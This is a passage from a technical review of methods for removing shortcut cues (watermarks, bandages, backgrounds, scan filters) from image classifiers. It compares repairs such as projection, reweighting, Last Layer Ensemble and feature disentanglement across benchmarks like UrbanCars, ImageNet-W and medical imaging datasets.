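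Wang and Lu then trained a small module that selects a layer for each picture and fills in what the activations would have been without the cue. On Waterbirds, it raised accuracy on the worst group, the combination of bird and background with the most errors, from 75.8% to 93.8%. Using one fixed layer for all pictures gave 91.4%. The method requires the cue's location and, for training, matching pictures without the cue. Wang and Lu replaced activations only at the cue's original location, so a projection applied across the whole image might still work in later layers.

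### When the added artefact differs from the real one

Retraining avoids erasing a direction, but it depends on a good imitation of the artefact. Suppose a team pastes a copy of the horse tag into half of all its training pictures. The genuine tags still appear only on horses, so if the copies differ from them in sharpness, position or compression, a network can learn to ignore the copies and still treat a genuine tag as a sign of a horse. The marketplace detector failed in a similar way when it learned to recognise its team's re-encoder.

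If a network is repaired using an imitation of an unwanted feature, testing it with the same imitation would not reveal that it still relies on the real one. Anders and colleagues found this with ocarinas, small wind instruments that appeared in ImageNet with a coloured pattern. During training, they added the pattern's estimated direction to the network's activations. When they added the same direction in testing, the repaired network was almost as accurate as on clean pictures. But heatmaps of real ocarina pictures showed that it still relied on parts of the pattern. They suggest that the pattern varied too much for one direction to represent it, or that their example pictures did not define it well enough.

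Cutting artefacts from real pictures gives a more realistic test. In *Efficient Unsupervised Shortcut Learning Detection and Mitigation in Transformers* (2025), Kuhn, Sadiya and colleagues cut coloured bandages out of ISIC pictures that they had not used for training and pasted them onto pictures of malignant tumours, varying the size, colour and position to match the training data. A network with a bandage shortcut is most likely to get this combination wrong. A pasted bandage can still have unnatural edges, so photographs of malignant tumours beside real bandages would be better.

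### Erasing only when the artefact is present

Projection does much of its damage to pictures that never contained the artefact, so Bareeva and colleagues made the repair reactive. In one version, the network erases an artefact only if a separate linear classifier detects it. In another, it does so only if its first prediction is the class linked to the artefact. A third version requires both conditions.

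The next table gives the accuracy of three networks on ISIC 2019. The clean pictures have no known artefact. For the other results, the team added a light reflection to every test picture.

| Network and test pictures | No repair | Always erase | Erase if linked class predicted | Erase if artefact detected | Erase if both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, clean | 83.3% | 61.0% | 83.3% | 83.0% | 83.0% |
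| ResNet-18, reflection | 50.1% | 45.1% | 59.5% | 46.2% | 50.3% |
| VGG-16, clean | 79.5% | 63.8% | 78.2% | 79.2% | 79.2% |
| VGG-16, reflection | 20.1% | 56.8% | 47.7% | 27.6% | 27.4% |
| EfficientNet-B0, clean | 85.3% | 51.5% | 78.6% | 83.5% | 84.4% |
| EfficientNet-B0, reflection | 57.9% | 51.7% | 65.7% | 59.8% | 63.0% |

Always erasing the feature lowered accuracy on clean pictures by 16 to 34 points. Erasing it only when both conditions were met lowered that accuracy by less than one point, but on pictures with reflections it helped VGG-16 much less and barely helped ResNet-18. High accuracy on clean pictures doesn't show that a reactive repair works, because a repair that never switches on would score just as well.

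Bareeva and colleagues attribute some of the failures to the conditions, which can miss an artefact. Their reflection detector for VGG-16 was 93.4% accurate on held-out pictures. But that set could include up to five clean pictures for every one with a reflection, so a detector could miss a third of the reflections and still score about 94%. Their detector had also learned from real reflections, while the test used pasted ones.

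The green box in the bird pictures also gave mixed results. Bareeva and colleagues added the box to a third of one class's training pictures and labelled those pictures as the other class. On test pictures with the box, ResNet-18 was right 12.1% of the time. Always erasing the box raised this to 100% but cut accuracy on clean pictures from 98.8% to 40.1%. Erasing it only when detected gave 97.0% with the box and 97.6% without. But for VGG-16 and EfficientNet-B0, no version raised accuracy on pictures with the box above the original 27.3% and 6.1%, respectively. Erasing selectively does not help if the erased direction is wrong or the network can still detect the artefact in another way.

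### Repairs for vision transformers

Vision transformers divide an image into patches and exchange information between them at every layer, so an artefact in one corner can soon affect the whole representation. Researchers have adapted both retraining and erasing to these networks.

*Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning* (2026) retrains a transformer to rely on meaningful parts of an object, which a vision-language model helps to locate. Nobody has to imitate the artefact or outline the objects by hand. Such methods adjust a network's relevance maps, but Anders and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers changed these maps arbitrarily without changing the predictions. A better map therefore does not prove that the network has stopped using an artefact.

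Kuhn and colleagues' framework looks for shortcuts without labels for them and then reduces their effect. They report significant gains in average and worst-group accuracy, with little human annotation and on consumer hardware. The framework addresses a practical weakness of the earlier repairs, which require someone to identify the artefact and collect examples of it first.

Other methods try to erase more specific features than a single direction estimated from example pictures. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) traces which concepts are active in a CLIP transformer for pictures with land and water backgrounds, then removes the misleading ones. Its method outperformed one that used hand-picked background concepts, such as "forest" and "bamboo", on the worst group, waterbirds photographed on land.

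*Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders* (Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues, 2026) proposes a lightweight repair for cases where retraining or collecting more data is impractical. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a network's activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active for any one picture. If a feature responds only to bandages, removing it should do little harm on clean pictures. If it also responds to signs of disease, removing it would do the same kind of damage as erasing a shared direction.

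## Watermarks and backgrounds when only one cue is fixed

Researchers mostly tested the repairs for tags and bandages on one cue at a time. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) tested what happens to a second cue when a repair addresses only the first. They built one dataset in which they controlled both cues, and another based on a watermark they noticed in ImageNet.

### Two cues in pictures of cars

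Each picture in UrbanCars, the controlled dataset, is a composite, with a car in the centre and a smaller object to its right pasted onto a background. The classifier has to tell urban cars, such as sedans and hatchbacks, from country cars, such as trucks and vans. Alleys and fire hydrants usually accompany urban cars, while forest roads and cows usually accompany country cars.

The 8,000 training images are split evenly between two types of car. The background matches the type of car in 95% of the images, and the object also matches it in 95%, independently of the background. Both cues therefore match in 90.25% of the images, and neither matches in 0.25%, or 20 images. The test set contains every combination of car, background and object equally often.

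Li and colleagues first compute in-distribution accuracy, which weights each combination by its frequency in training. They then measure reliance on each cue with a gap:

background gap = accuracy when only the background mismatches − in-distribution accuracy.

The object gap is the same calculation for images where only the object mismatches, and the combined gap is for images where both cues mismatch. A more negative gap means the mismatch does more harm. Earlier studies mostly reported worst-group accuracy. In UrbanCars the worst group is usually the one with both cues mismatched, so this measure can't show which cue caused the errors.

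An ordinary ResNet-50 had an in-distribution accuracy of 97.6%, a background gap of −15.3 points and an object gap of −11.2 points. The combined gap was −69.2 points, so accuracy was only about 28% when both cues mismatched, well below the 50% expected from guessing. The combined gap is much larger than the sum of the other two, which suggests that when only one cue mismatched, the other often kept the prediction correct.

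### Repairs with labels for one cue

Some repairs need a label for each training image that records its background or object. Li and colleagues tested four:

- Subsampling discards images until every combination of car type and labelled cue is equally common.
- Last-layer retraining trains a network on all the images, freezes it, and retrains only the final layer on a subsampled set.
- Group-robust training gives more weight to the combinations with the highest loss.
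- Domain-independent training learns a separate final classifier for each value of the cue.

Subsampling repairs the dataset, group-robust and domain-independent training repair the model, and last-layer retraining does both. Each table cell lists the background gap, then the object gap.

| Repair | Background labels only | Object labels only | Labels for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −14.6 / −11.3 | −15.4 / −11.0 | −15.3 / −11.2 |
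| Group-robust training | −4.2 / −26.9 | −31.4 / −0.5 | −10.9 / −3.6 |
| Domain-independent training | +2.2 / −27.0 | −36.1 / +2.8 | −2.2 / −1.0 |
| Subsampling | +1.3 / −36.4 | −60.2 / +2.5 | −4.7 / −0.3 |
| Last-layer retraining | −9.8 / −13.6 | −19.1 / −8.6 | −10.7 / −6.9 |

The first row varies slightly because the team also used the available labels to decide when to stop training. Whenever a repair used labels for only one cue, it shrank the gap for that cue and widened the gap for the other. Subsampling by object, for example, almost quadrupled the background gap.

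Subsampling also discards most of the data. With labels for one cue, the smallest combination has 200 images, so the balanced set has 800. With labels for both, the smallest has 10 and the balanced set has 80, which probably explains why in-distribution accuracy fell to 71.1%. A network trained on so few images may not learn the shapes of cars well, which could account for part of the −60.2. But group-robust and domain-independent training discard no images, and they also more than doubled the gap for the unlabelled cue.

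Last-layer retraining used the same kind of balanced set as subsampling but kept the features the network had learned from all 8,000 images. It did the least harm to the unlabelled cue but also repaired the least, leaving a combined gap of −45.2 even with labels for both cues.

### Why the other gap grows

A repair with labels only for the background gives more weight to images with a mismatched background. In most of those images the object still matches, so the network can classify them correctly from the object.

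In this invented example, a training set has 1,000 pictures of each type of car. The background matches the car type in 900 of them, and the object also matches in 900, independently of the background. The car's shape indicates the right type 75% of the time. The repair reweights the images so that matching and mismatched backgrounds count equally. The table shows one type of car.

| Background | Object | Images | Weight after repair | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
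|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches | Matches | 810 | 450 | 100% | 100% |
| Mismatches | Matches | 90 | 450 | 75% | 100% |
| Matches | Mismatches | 90 | 50 | 75% | 0% |
| Mismatches | Mismatches | 10 | 50 | 0% | 0% |

Images on which a network does better by using the object than the background now count five times as much as before, while those on which it does better by using the background count only slightly more than half as much.

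The accuracies come from the log-odds rule in the earlier three-cue example, where shape has a weight of 1.10 and the background and object have weights of 2.20 each. When only the object mismatches, the background cancels it and the answer depends on shape alone. The repair reduces the background's weight to zero, so the object outweighs shape and the classifier is always wrong on these images. The object gap widens from −19.5 to −90 points, while the background gap goes from −19.5 to +10. Some of the gaps in UrbanCars are also positive.

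But the object's weight is 2.20 both before and after the repair, so the classifier doesn't depend on it any more strongly. It makes more errors on these images because it has lost the cue that used to compensate. A wider gap is therefore evidence of new errors but doesn't prove that reliance has moved to the second cue.

Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, proved that this happens generally in a simple linear model. Each cue j has a strength s_j, like the weights above. For a group of images whose shape points the right way, the margin is

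M = s_shape + Σ s_j (matching cues) − Σ s_j (mismatched cues),

where the sums include only cues that nobody has repaired. The classifier is right if M is positive. Repairing a matching cue subtracts its strength from M, so the group goes from right to wrong exactly when 0 < M ≤ s_j. In the example, M is 1.10 and the background's strength is 2.20.

Each further repair helps the worst group, because all of that group's cues favor the wrong class. In the example, its margin rises from −3.30 to −1.10, but the classifier still gets this group wrong. The classifier becomes reliable once shape outweighs all the remaining cues combined, so not every cue has to be repaired.

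Alavi tested the effect of fixing only one cue with photographs of birds pasted onto land or water scenes. The background matched the type of bird in 95% of images, and a semi-transparent watermark matched it in 90%. Replacing backgrounds at random during training lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark did not match the bird. Randomising the watermark instead lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 86.2% on images where only the background did not match. Worst-group accuracy rose from 66.5% to 93.4% with the background repair, 85.8% with the watermark repair and 98.2% with both.

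Lost support also explained much of the effect in a deep network trained on pictures of cats and dogs with four added cues. Alavi measured how much each cue changed the network's scores, subtracted the repaired cue's effect, and used the result to predict each group's new accuracy. The predicted and observed changes in accuracy correlated at 0.85. Li and colleagues didn't make this measurement on UrbanCars, so the wider gaps they found could reflect both lost support and greater reliance on the second cue.

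### Repairs that guess the cue

Other repairs use no cue labels in training and try to infer them from an ordinary network's early mistakes. JTT (Just Train Twice) trains a network briefly, then trains a new one with extra weight on the images the first got wrong. EIIL also starts with a briefly trained network, but uses it to sort the images into groups for group-robust training.

This works only for the cue that the first network is using. After one epoch (one pass through the training data), an ordinary network's answers agreed with the background 82.6% of the time and with the object 60.6% of the time. After two epochs, both figures were about 71%. One more epoch changed which gap the repair reduced.

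| Repair | Epochs in first training | Background gap | Object gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | −15.3 | −11.2 |
| JTT | 1 | −8.1 | −13.3 |
| JTT | 2 | −23.3 | −5.3 |
| EIIL | 1 | −4.2 | −24.7 |
| EIIL | 2 | −21.5 | −6.8 |

These methods still used some labels, because Li and colleagues chose when to stop training using validation-set labels for both cues. When Alavi rebuilt UrbanCars and ran JTT with three random seeds, JTT again nearly closed the background gap, to −1.2 points, but widened the object gap from −10.1 to −16.4 points.

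Changing the images without considering both cues had mixed results. CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one training picture into another and mixes their labels, cut the object gap to −4.8 but tripled the background gap to −45.0. A more targeted method altered either the car or everything around it. This eliminated the object gap and left the background gap at −16.0. Li and colleagues also count that background result as amplification, but it is only 0.7 points worse than with no repair.

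### The carton watermark in ImageNet

Many ImageNet training pictures of cartons have a Chinese watermark across the middle, often the name of a carton factory or a contact person. None of the carton pictures in ImageNet's validation set has one, and an ordinary ResNet-50 recognised only 48% of them, compared with 76% of images overall. Anders and colleagues had already repaired a network that used a carton watermark.

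Li and colleagues built ImageNet-W by adding a transparent watermark, the Chinese word for "shortcut" repeated three times, to every validation image. They measure reliance on it with the watermark gap, which is the change in accuracy over all 1,000 categories, and the carton gap, which is the change for cartons alone. A network that treats the watermark as a sign of a carton should do worse overall and better on cartons.

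Adding the watermark lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by 26.7 points overall but raised it by 40 points on cartons. It raised the average probability the network gave to "carton" by only 7.6 points, so most of the lost accuracy probably came from errors other than predicting "carton". The watermark covers part of the picture, and its strokes may resemble other objects. The rise on cartons is therefore better evidence than the overall drop that the network uses the watermark as a shortcut.

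The next table compares repairs that alter the training images. For each, the team retrained only the last layer of a ResNet-50. The texture gap is the drop in accuracy on pictures redrawn in the style of paintings, and the background gap is the drop when a background from a random category replaces one from the object's own category.

| Repair | Watermark gap | Carton gap | Texture gap | Background gap |
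|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −25.40 | +30 | −69.43 | −5.19 |
| Random watermarks | −5.78 | +14 | −69.31 | −5.34 |
| Style transfer | −25.93 | +36 | −63.99 | −5.66 |
| Background replacement | −25.01 | +36 | −68.41 | −4.67 |

Each repair reduced reliance on the cue it targeted. But background replacement and style transfer, which redraws photographs in other styles to remove their natural texture, both increased the carton gap. Li and colleagues point out that the watermark stays visible after either change and that style transfer can make it more prominent.

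The explanation is plausible, but the evidence is much weaker than for UrbanCars. ImageNet's validation set has 50 pictures of cartons, so an increase from 30 to 36 points amounts to three pictures. Background replacement also slightly improved the watermark gap over all categories. Several other increases that the team marks as amplification are just as small. JTT's carton gap of +32, for example, differs from the unrepaired network's by one picture.

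### Larger and newer models on the watermark test

In 2023 tests, larger models were less sensitive to the watermark but still used it. When the watermark was added to images, CLIP, classifying without any ImageNet training, lost 4.4 points of accuracy overall and gained 12 on cartons. A very large transformer pretrained on 3.6 billion Instagram pictures and fine-tuned on ImageNet lost 3.1 and gained 18. Li and colleagues also found watermarked cartons in LAION, which some versions of CLIP were trained on, so more data doesn't necessarily remove the association.

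*SwordBench* (2026) adapts the test to CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2, using ten ImageNet categories. Its watermarks are words such as "church", and it looks for pairings of image and word that greatly reduce accuracy. It suggests that DINOv2, which was trained only on images, doesn't learn to attend to this text the way CLIP and SigLIP do. The adapted test measures whether a model responds to written words more than whether it associates watermarks with cartons, so it doesn't update the 2023 figures. Neither set of results covers the large multimodal models that most people use in 2026.

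### Last Layer Ensemble

Training one classifier on every kind of altered image at once can fail if a change that hides one cue makes another more prominent. Li and colleagues therefore gave each kind of change its own final layer. Their method, Last Layer Ensemble, has four steps:

1. For each known cue, make copies of the training images with that cue altered. In UrbanCars, this means swapping in a background or an object associated with the other type of car.
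2. Pass all the images through one shared network and train a separate final layer on each kind of altered image, plus one on the originals.
3. Train another layer to predict which change, if any, an image has been through. Its errors don't update the shared network, which might otherwise learn the cues more strongly.
4. For a new image, combine the final layers' scores, giving more weight to those trained on changes like the one it seems to show.

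If z_d(x) is the score from the final layer for change d, and P(d | x) is the predicted probability of that change, the combined score is

z(x) = Σ P(d | x) z_d(x).

On UrbanCars, the method had a background gap of −2.1, an object gap of −2.7 and a combined gap of −5.9, with an in-distribution accuracy of 96.7%. On ImageNet, it reduced the carton gap from 30 to 10 points and also reduced the texture and background gaps. Choosing the weights separately for each image was important, since the carton gap was 36 points when the team averaged the final layers instead.

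Most of the other methods had no information about at least one cue, while Last Layer Ensemble had a targeted change for each. Domain-independent training with labels for both cues is a fairer comparison. When both cues mismatched, it was about 89% accurate and Last Layer Ensemble was about 91% accurate. The gap was larger on ordinary images, where Last Layer Ensemble was 96.7% accurate and domain-independent training was 89.0% accurate.

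The method doesn't need a label for each image's background or object, but its users must know the kinds of cue in advance and be able to alter each one without changing the car. That was easy in UrbanCars because the researchers had assembled the pictures from separate parts. The method would not have helped the marketplace team with the trace of "our re-encoder" until they had discovered that trace. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method may increase reliance on unknown cues.

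### Repairs for several unnamed cues

Later methods try to handle several cues without requiring the user to list them. *MAVias* (Sarridis, Koutlis and colleagues, 2024) uses an image tagger with a vocabulary of 4,585 words to describe each training picture. A language model then flags the tags that are irrelevant to the category, such as "road" or "cow" for a type of car, and a vision-language model turns those tags into a list of numbers.

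During training, a small extra branch produces a score from the irrelevant tags alone, and MAVias adds it to the main network's score:

z = z_main + z_tags.

If the tags already give the right answer, the combined score is right and the main network has little to correct, so it learns mostly from images in which the tags don't help. After training, only the main network remains. The branch captured the cues in UrbanCars well. It was right on 98.4% of the urban cars with two urban cues and on none of the ten with two country cues.

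The main network had a background gap of −4.1, an object gap of −2.4 and a combined gap of −6.7. Its in-distribution accuracy was 92.8%, below that of Last Layer Ensemble. The language model recognised only 71.7% of the tags relevant to the type of car. MAVias treated the rest as irrelevant, which may have trained the network to rely less on real evidence.

The tests don't measure reliance on cues that MAVias missed. Both cues in UrbanCars are easy to describe in words, and the team's more open-ended tests group images by MAVias's own tags. A compression trace would have no tag, so neither the repair nor the tests would cover it.

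In *MiMu*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) train two transformers without trying to identify the cues. They train the first with an extra penalty for confident mistakes, because networks that use shortcuts are often overconfident. They train the second to imitate the first one's predictions and its attention, the weights that show how much it uses each part of an image. Randomly hiding some of those parts is meant to stop the second network from depending on one region.

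For one test, the researchers used ImageNet-9, a version of ImageNet with nine broad categories, and marked the training images with watermarks linked to the categories. Their largest test used 200 categories and included paintings, cartoons and other artistic versions of the objects.

| Test images | Ordinary transformer | MiMu |
|---|---|---|
| Nine categories, ordinary images | 98.0% | 97.8% |
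| Nine categories, random backgrounds | 77.1% | 80.2% |
| Nine categories, another category's watermark | 73.6% | 80.4% |
| Nine categories, both changes | 74.2% | 78.7% |
| 200 categories, artistic versions | 38.8% | 42.5% |

Accuracy rose for every altered cue, so the repair didn't simply shift the network's reliance from backgrounds to watermarks. MiMu isn't designed around any particular cue, so this result is some evidence that it could help with unfamiliar ones. But Zhao and colleagues tested only backgrounds, textures and watermarks in their image experiments, and the network could still have begun to rely on something else.

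To test untargeted cues directly, Alavi added eight artificial cues to the pictures of cats and dogs and repaired only four. On images in which the repaired cues matched and one or more of the others didn't, accuracy fell by an average of 42.4 points. It dropped clearly in 11 of the 15 groups of such images and rose in none. The repair hadn't made the network more resistant to cues in general.

Alavi's method, PEEL, searches for cues by editing images and measuring how much the network's score changes. It then retrains the network on images with those cues randomised and searches again. On UrbanCars, with exact edits of the background and object, PEEL raised worst-group accuracy from 20.0% to 94.1%. With edits from an image generator, it reached only 72.0%, mainly because many edits did not change the cue.

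Edits can also damage the object the network should recognise. In the bird pictures, worst-group accuracy fell from 93.4% to 63.4% when the repair covered only the background and 5% of the edits also swapped in the wrong type of bird. PEEL therefore checks a sample of each kind of edit before training on it.

The search has to measure scores instead of counting changed answers. With eight cues in each picture, altering one rarely changed the network's answer, because the other seven outweighed it. A search based on changed answers found no cues in three of five runs, while one based on scores found all eight.

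## Data rebalancing and feature separation in medical scans

Few studies test a dataset repair, a model repair and both together on the same network. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) does so on three tasks. The marketplace factorial experiment had a similar design, but its model repair only switched off hand-designed features, whereas Müller and Berens's repairs change what the whole network learns.

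The task most similar to the file format problem uses optical coherence tomography, which scans the retina in cross-section. The network has to detect drusen, deposits that can be a sign of macular degeneration. Müller and Berens passed some of the scans through a filter that suppresses one narrow band of fine detail, to imitate a difference in how scans were acquired. Like a compression trace, the filter affects the whole image and has no connection with disease.

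In the second task, the network must detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays, and the misleading cue is the patient's sex. In the third, it must sort handwritten digits into low (0 to 4) and high (5 to 9), and the cue is stroke thickness.

### One cue, reversed in the test

In each training set, the label and the cue match in 95% of images. For example, most scans with drusen have the filter, and most scans without drusen don't. One test set reverses this pairing, so the label and the cue match in only 5% of images.

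A network that used only the filter would have an AUROC of 95% on scans like those in training and 5% on the inverted test (chance is 50%). A network that ignored the filter would score about the same on both.

The original retinal test set contains no filtered scans, and every network scored an AUROC of 98 or 99 on it. That includes the unrepaired network, whose AUROC fell to 74 on the inverted test, so testing only on ordinary scans would not have revealed the problem.

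### Three ways to weaken the cue

Rebalancing repeats images with rare combinations of label and cue until all four combinations are equally common. An earlier version of the study, *Benchmarking Dependence Measures to Prevent Shortcut Learning in Medical Imaging* (Müller, Fay and colleagues, 2024), had 10,400 chest X-rays in each common combination and 546 in each rare one. Balancing them means showing each rare image about 19 times as often as each common one, which on average has the same effect as Makar and colleagues' reweighting formula.

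Adversarial training adds a second classifier that learns to predict the filter from the network's features. A gradient reversal layer flips the sign of the updates that this classifier sends back to the rest of the network, so the features change in whatever way makes the filter harder to predict. The features therefore minimise

loss = L(drusen) − λ L(filter),

where each L is a classifier's prediction error and λ sets how much the second one counts.

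Feature separation splits the representation in two. The network reduces each scan to four numbers. One linear classifier predicts drusen from the first two, z₁, and another predicts the filter from the last two, z₂. Training minimises

loss = ½ [L(drusen from z₁) + L(filter from z₂)] + λ D(z₁, z₂),

where D measures how strongly the two halves depend on each other. Erasing a direction after training leaves the network with whatever else it has already learned, but this penalty acts during training, so the network can still learn better evidence of drusen.

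Müller and Berens tried several versions of D, including distance correlation. This measures how far apart each pair of scans in a batch is in z₁ and in z₂. After adjusting for average distances, it checks whether pairs that are far apart in one half also tend to be far apart in the other. It ranges from 0, which means the halves are independent, to 1.

Mutual information measures how much information one half contains about the other. To estimate it, an extra network learns to tell whether a pair of z₁ and z₂ comes from the same scan or has been shuffled between scans. The penalty increases as this becomes easier.

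### Results on the inverted test

The table gives the average AUROC over five training runs and its standard deviation.

| Repair | Retinal scans | Chest X-rays | Digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74 ± 15 | 46 ± 4 | 88 ± 3 |
| Rebalancing | 90 ± 9 | 84 ± 5 | 97 ± 0 |
| Adversarial training | 93 ± 5 | 64 ± 4 | 96 ± 1 |
| Adversarial training and rebalancing | 92 ± 4 | 72 ± 9 | 96 ± 1 |
| Distance correlation | 88 ± 5 | 49 ± 9 | 92 ± 1 |
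| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 98 ± 0 | 85 ± 4 | 98 ± 0 |
| Mutual information | 97 ± 1 | 85 ± 3 | 98 ± 1 |
| Mutual information and rebalancing | 97 ± 2 | 84 ± 3 | 97 ± 1 |

Müller and Berens conclude that the best models combine rebalancing with feature separation. The results on retinal scans support this. Distance correlation with rebalancing scored 98, well above either repair alone. Its five runs hardly differed, while the results of rebalancing alone varied widely.

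The chest X-ray results don't support the view that rebalancing and distance correlation complement each other. Müller and Berens take the 36-point gain from adding rebalancing to distance correlation as a sign that they do, but rebalancing alone gained 38 points over no repair, so distance correlation contributed almost nothing. Adding adversarial training to rebalancing even lowered the score from 84 to 72.

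Without any change to the data, mutual information did about as well as the best combination, but it was slow to train. On the retinal scans it took 76 minutes, compared with 10 for distance correlation with rebalancing and 6 for rebalancing alone. On the digits it took more than eight hours, while the combination took three minutes.

The benefit also depends on how strongly the cue matches the label. On the retinal scans, clear gains appeared only when the match in training reached about 90%, and they grew to between 40 and 50 points at 98%. On the chest X-rays, several repairs already helped at 70% to 85%.

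Like reweighting, rebalancing can't help with GenImage or the marketplace collection, which contain no exceptions. Feature separation would fail there too, because its two classifiers would learn from identical labels, so the network couldn't learn which half should hold which cue.

### Why distance correlation needed rebalancing

Funke, Vicol and colleagues (2021), in *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts*, proved that if two attributes are correlated, two independent halves of a representation cannot each contain full information about their own attribute. When filter and drusen match in 95% of scans, knowing whether a scan has the filter provides about 0.71 of the one bit needed to know whether it shows drusen. If z₁ identified every case of drusen and z₂ every filtered scan, the halves would therefore be strongly dependent. The penalty on that dependence pushes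 the model away from identifying both correctly. Rebalancing the data removes the correlation between drusen and filter, so the penalty no longer conflicts with accuracy.

Adversarial training has the same difficulty, because features that reveal nothing about the filter can't fully reveal a diagnosis that usually matches it.

Funke and colleagues propose penalising only the dependence that remains once an attribute is known, much like the condition Veitch and colleagues derived. In a simple linear example, the ordinary penalty lowered the share of variance explained on uncorrelated test data from 87.6% to 65.0%, while the conditional penalty raised it to 90.9%. Müller and Berens did not include a conditional penalty in their comparison.

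Mutual information worked without rebalancing, but it reduced performance on familiar data. In the 2024 version of the chest X-ray test, it raised AUROC from 45.8 to 87.7 on the inverted set and lowered it from 98.5 to 93.8 on held-out images with the training pairing. Distance correlation kept AUROC at 98.3 on the held-out images but reached only 53.4 on the inverted set, so it had barely changed what the network relied on.

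The way Müller and Berens chose their final models may have added to this difference. In each run they kept the version with the lowest loss on validation images. For the unbalanced methods, these images had the same 95% match as the training images, so this choice favoured versions that still used the cue.

### A cue that stays in the features

A model can score well on the inverted test and still encode the cue in its features. Müller and Berens tried to predict the cue from each image's 30 nearest neighbours in the feature space meant for the diagnosis. They used a balanced test set, where chance is 50%.

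| Repair | Accuracy at predicting the filter | Accuracy at predicting sex |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 85% |
| Rebalancing | 80% | 67% |
| Adversarial training | 76% | 69% |
| Distance correlation | 77% | 76% |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 55% | 54% |
| Mutual information | 53% | 52% |

Rebalancing raised AUROC on the retinal scans by 16 points but left the filter almost as easy to predict as before. Only distance correlation with rebalancing and the two versions of mutual information came close to chance on both tasks.

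The most extreme case combined rebalancing with another penalty, maximum mean discrepancy. The filter was then 96% predictable from the drusen features, though AUROC on the inverted test was 93. Müller and Berens suggest that this penalty is sensitive to how the features are distributed. Its formula suggests a more basic problem. The penalty is smallest when the overall distributions of z₁ and z₂ match, but features with matching distributions can still be dependent. If z₂ were an exact copy of z₁, the penalty would be close to zero. The results fit this explanation, since drusen were also 80% predictable from the features meant for the filter.

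### Whether a retained cue matters

A classifier can ignore a cue that its features contain. Suppose the first number in z₁ records drusen and the second records the filter. A linear classifier with weights of 1 and 0 uses only the first number, but the nearest-neighbour test uses both to measure distance, so it can still detect the filter.

Comparing AUROC across test sets shows whether a network uses the information it retains. With distance correlation and rebalancing, AUROC on the retinal scans was 99 when no scan had the filter and 98 on the inverted test. With rebalancing alone, it fell from 99 to 90, so at least some of those networks still used the filter. On the digits, rebalancing left stroke thickness 84% predictable, about as predictable as the filter, but AUROC fell only from 98 to 97.

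Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, found a similar mismatch in chest X-ray classifiers. They compared networks whose features predicted patients' ages about equally well. Performance differed by an average of 1.6% per decade of age when age was unrelated to disease in the training data, and by 47% when the researchers had exaggerated the link.

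One proposed test for whether a classifier uses age as a shortcut is to strengthen or weaken the age information during training and see whether its errors change. In a skin classifier that was much worse at recognising acne in older patients, doing this had no clear effect on the gap, so a shortcut was probably not the main cause.

The information a classifier retains about patients may matter more when it is used at another hospital. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild*, trained 3,456 chest X-ray classifiers on data from one hospital and tested them on data from others. Classifiers that encoded less about patients' age, sex and race were often fairer on the new data, while those that were fair on the original data did not reliably stay fair. This is a correlation across classifiers, so weaker encoding may not be the cause of the greater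 fairness.

Askari and Golnari (2026) give more direct evidence in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*. They removed information about age, sex and race from the outputs of frozen encoders so that a linear classifier could no longer detect it. This reduced differences between age groups in how often classifiers missed disease.

For a finished classifier, the inverted test is therefore more informative than the cue's predictability. Predictability matters more if a team plans to retrain the final layer, because retraining could lead the classifier to use the filter again.

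### More than one cue

In Müller and Berens's experiments, the misleading cue was known, labelled in every image and the only one they tried to remove. An AUROC of 98 on the inverted retinal test shows that the filter no longer misleads the network, but not that the network uses drusen to classify the scans. If scans with and without drusen also differed in some other way in both the training and test sets, a network could use that difference and get the same score. Müller and Berens acknowledge that networks may rely on other cues after a repair.

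Fay, Reguigui and colleagues (2025), in *MIMM-X*, tested repairs with two labelled cues. One task was to tell younger from older people in brain scans. In 90% of training images, both the person's sex and the study that supplied the scan matched the age group. The study of origin resembles a format signal, since studies can differ in their scanners and settings. The table gives accuracy on tests that reverse both cues, where guessing would score 50%.

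| Repair | Brain scans | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.2% | 42.6% |
| Mutual information, one cue only | 45.7% | 51.0% |
| Rebalancing for both cues | 81.9% | 70.3% |
| Mutual information, both cues | 82.8% | 70.4% |

Removing only one cue left accuracy near or below chance, much as in UrbanCars. Fay and colleagues stress that their method for both cues had the highest accuracy on the reversed tests, but it beat rebalancing by at most 0.9 points. On brain scans in which neither cue was related to age, rebalancing was more accurate (87.3% versus 82.6%). Both repairs need a label for every cue, so these results don't show what happens when a label is missing.

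### An earlier failure on skin lesions

Bissoto, Valle and Avila (2020), in *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?*, had much less success with seven cues at once. They labelled 2,594 skin lesion images by hand for dark corners, hair, gel borders, gel bubbles, rulers, ink marks and patches. They then built training and test sets in which the correlations between these artefacts and malignancy were reversed.

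The data repair replaced everything outside the lesion with the average training image. The model repair used gradient reversal, with a separate classifier for each artefact. On the reversed test, a ResNet-18 had an AUROC of 44.7 without a repair, 51.4 with gradient reversal and 62.4 with the background replaced. In a larger network, replacing the background raised AUROC only from 52.6 to 55.8.

Hair, bubbles and rulers often lie across the lesion, so changing the background can't remove them. Bissoto and colleagues concluded that researchers should deal with such cues in a network's features instead of in the pixels. But in their reversed test, changing the pixels worked better than gradient reversal. On a separate collection of skin pictures, gradient reversal raised AUROC from 72.2 to 76.0, while the average background lowered it to 70.5.

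These results conflict less with Müller and Berens's than they appear to. Gradient reversal was also a weak repair on the chest X-rays, where it reached 64. Rebalancing was the dataset repair that worked best on the X-rays, but Bissoto and colleagues did not try it. With seven artefacts and so few pictures, many combinations would have been rare or missing.

They also found that no single artefact was strongly related to malignancy in the original pictures. They suspected that networks were using differences in equipment or procedure that people can't see. Neither repair would have removed those differences, because nobody had labelled them.

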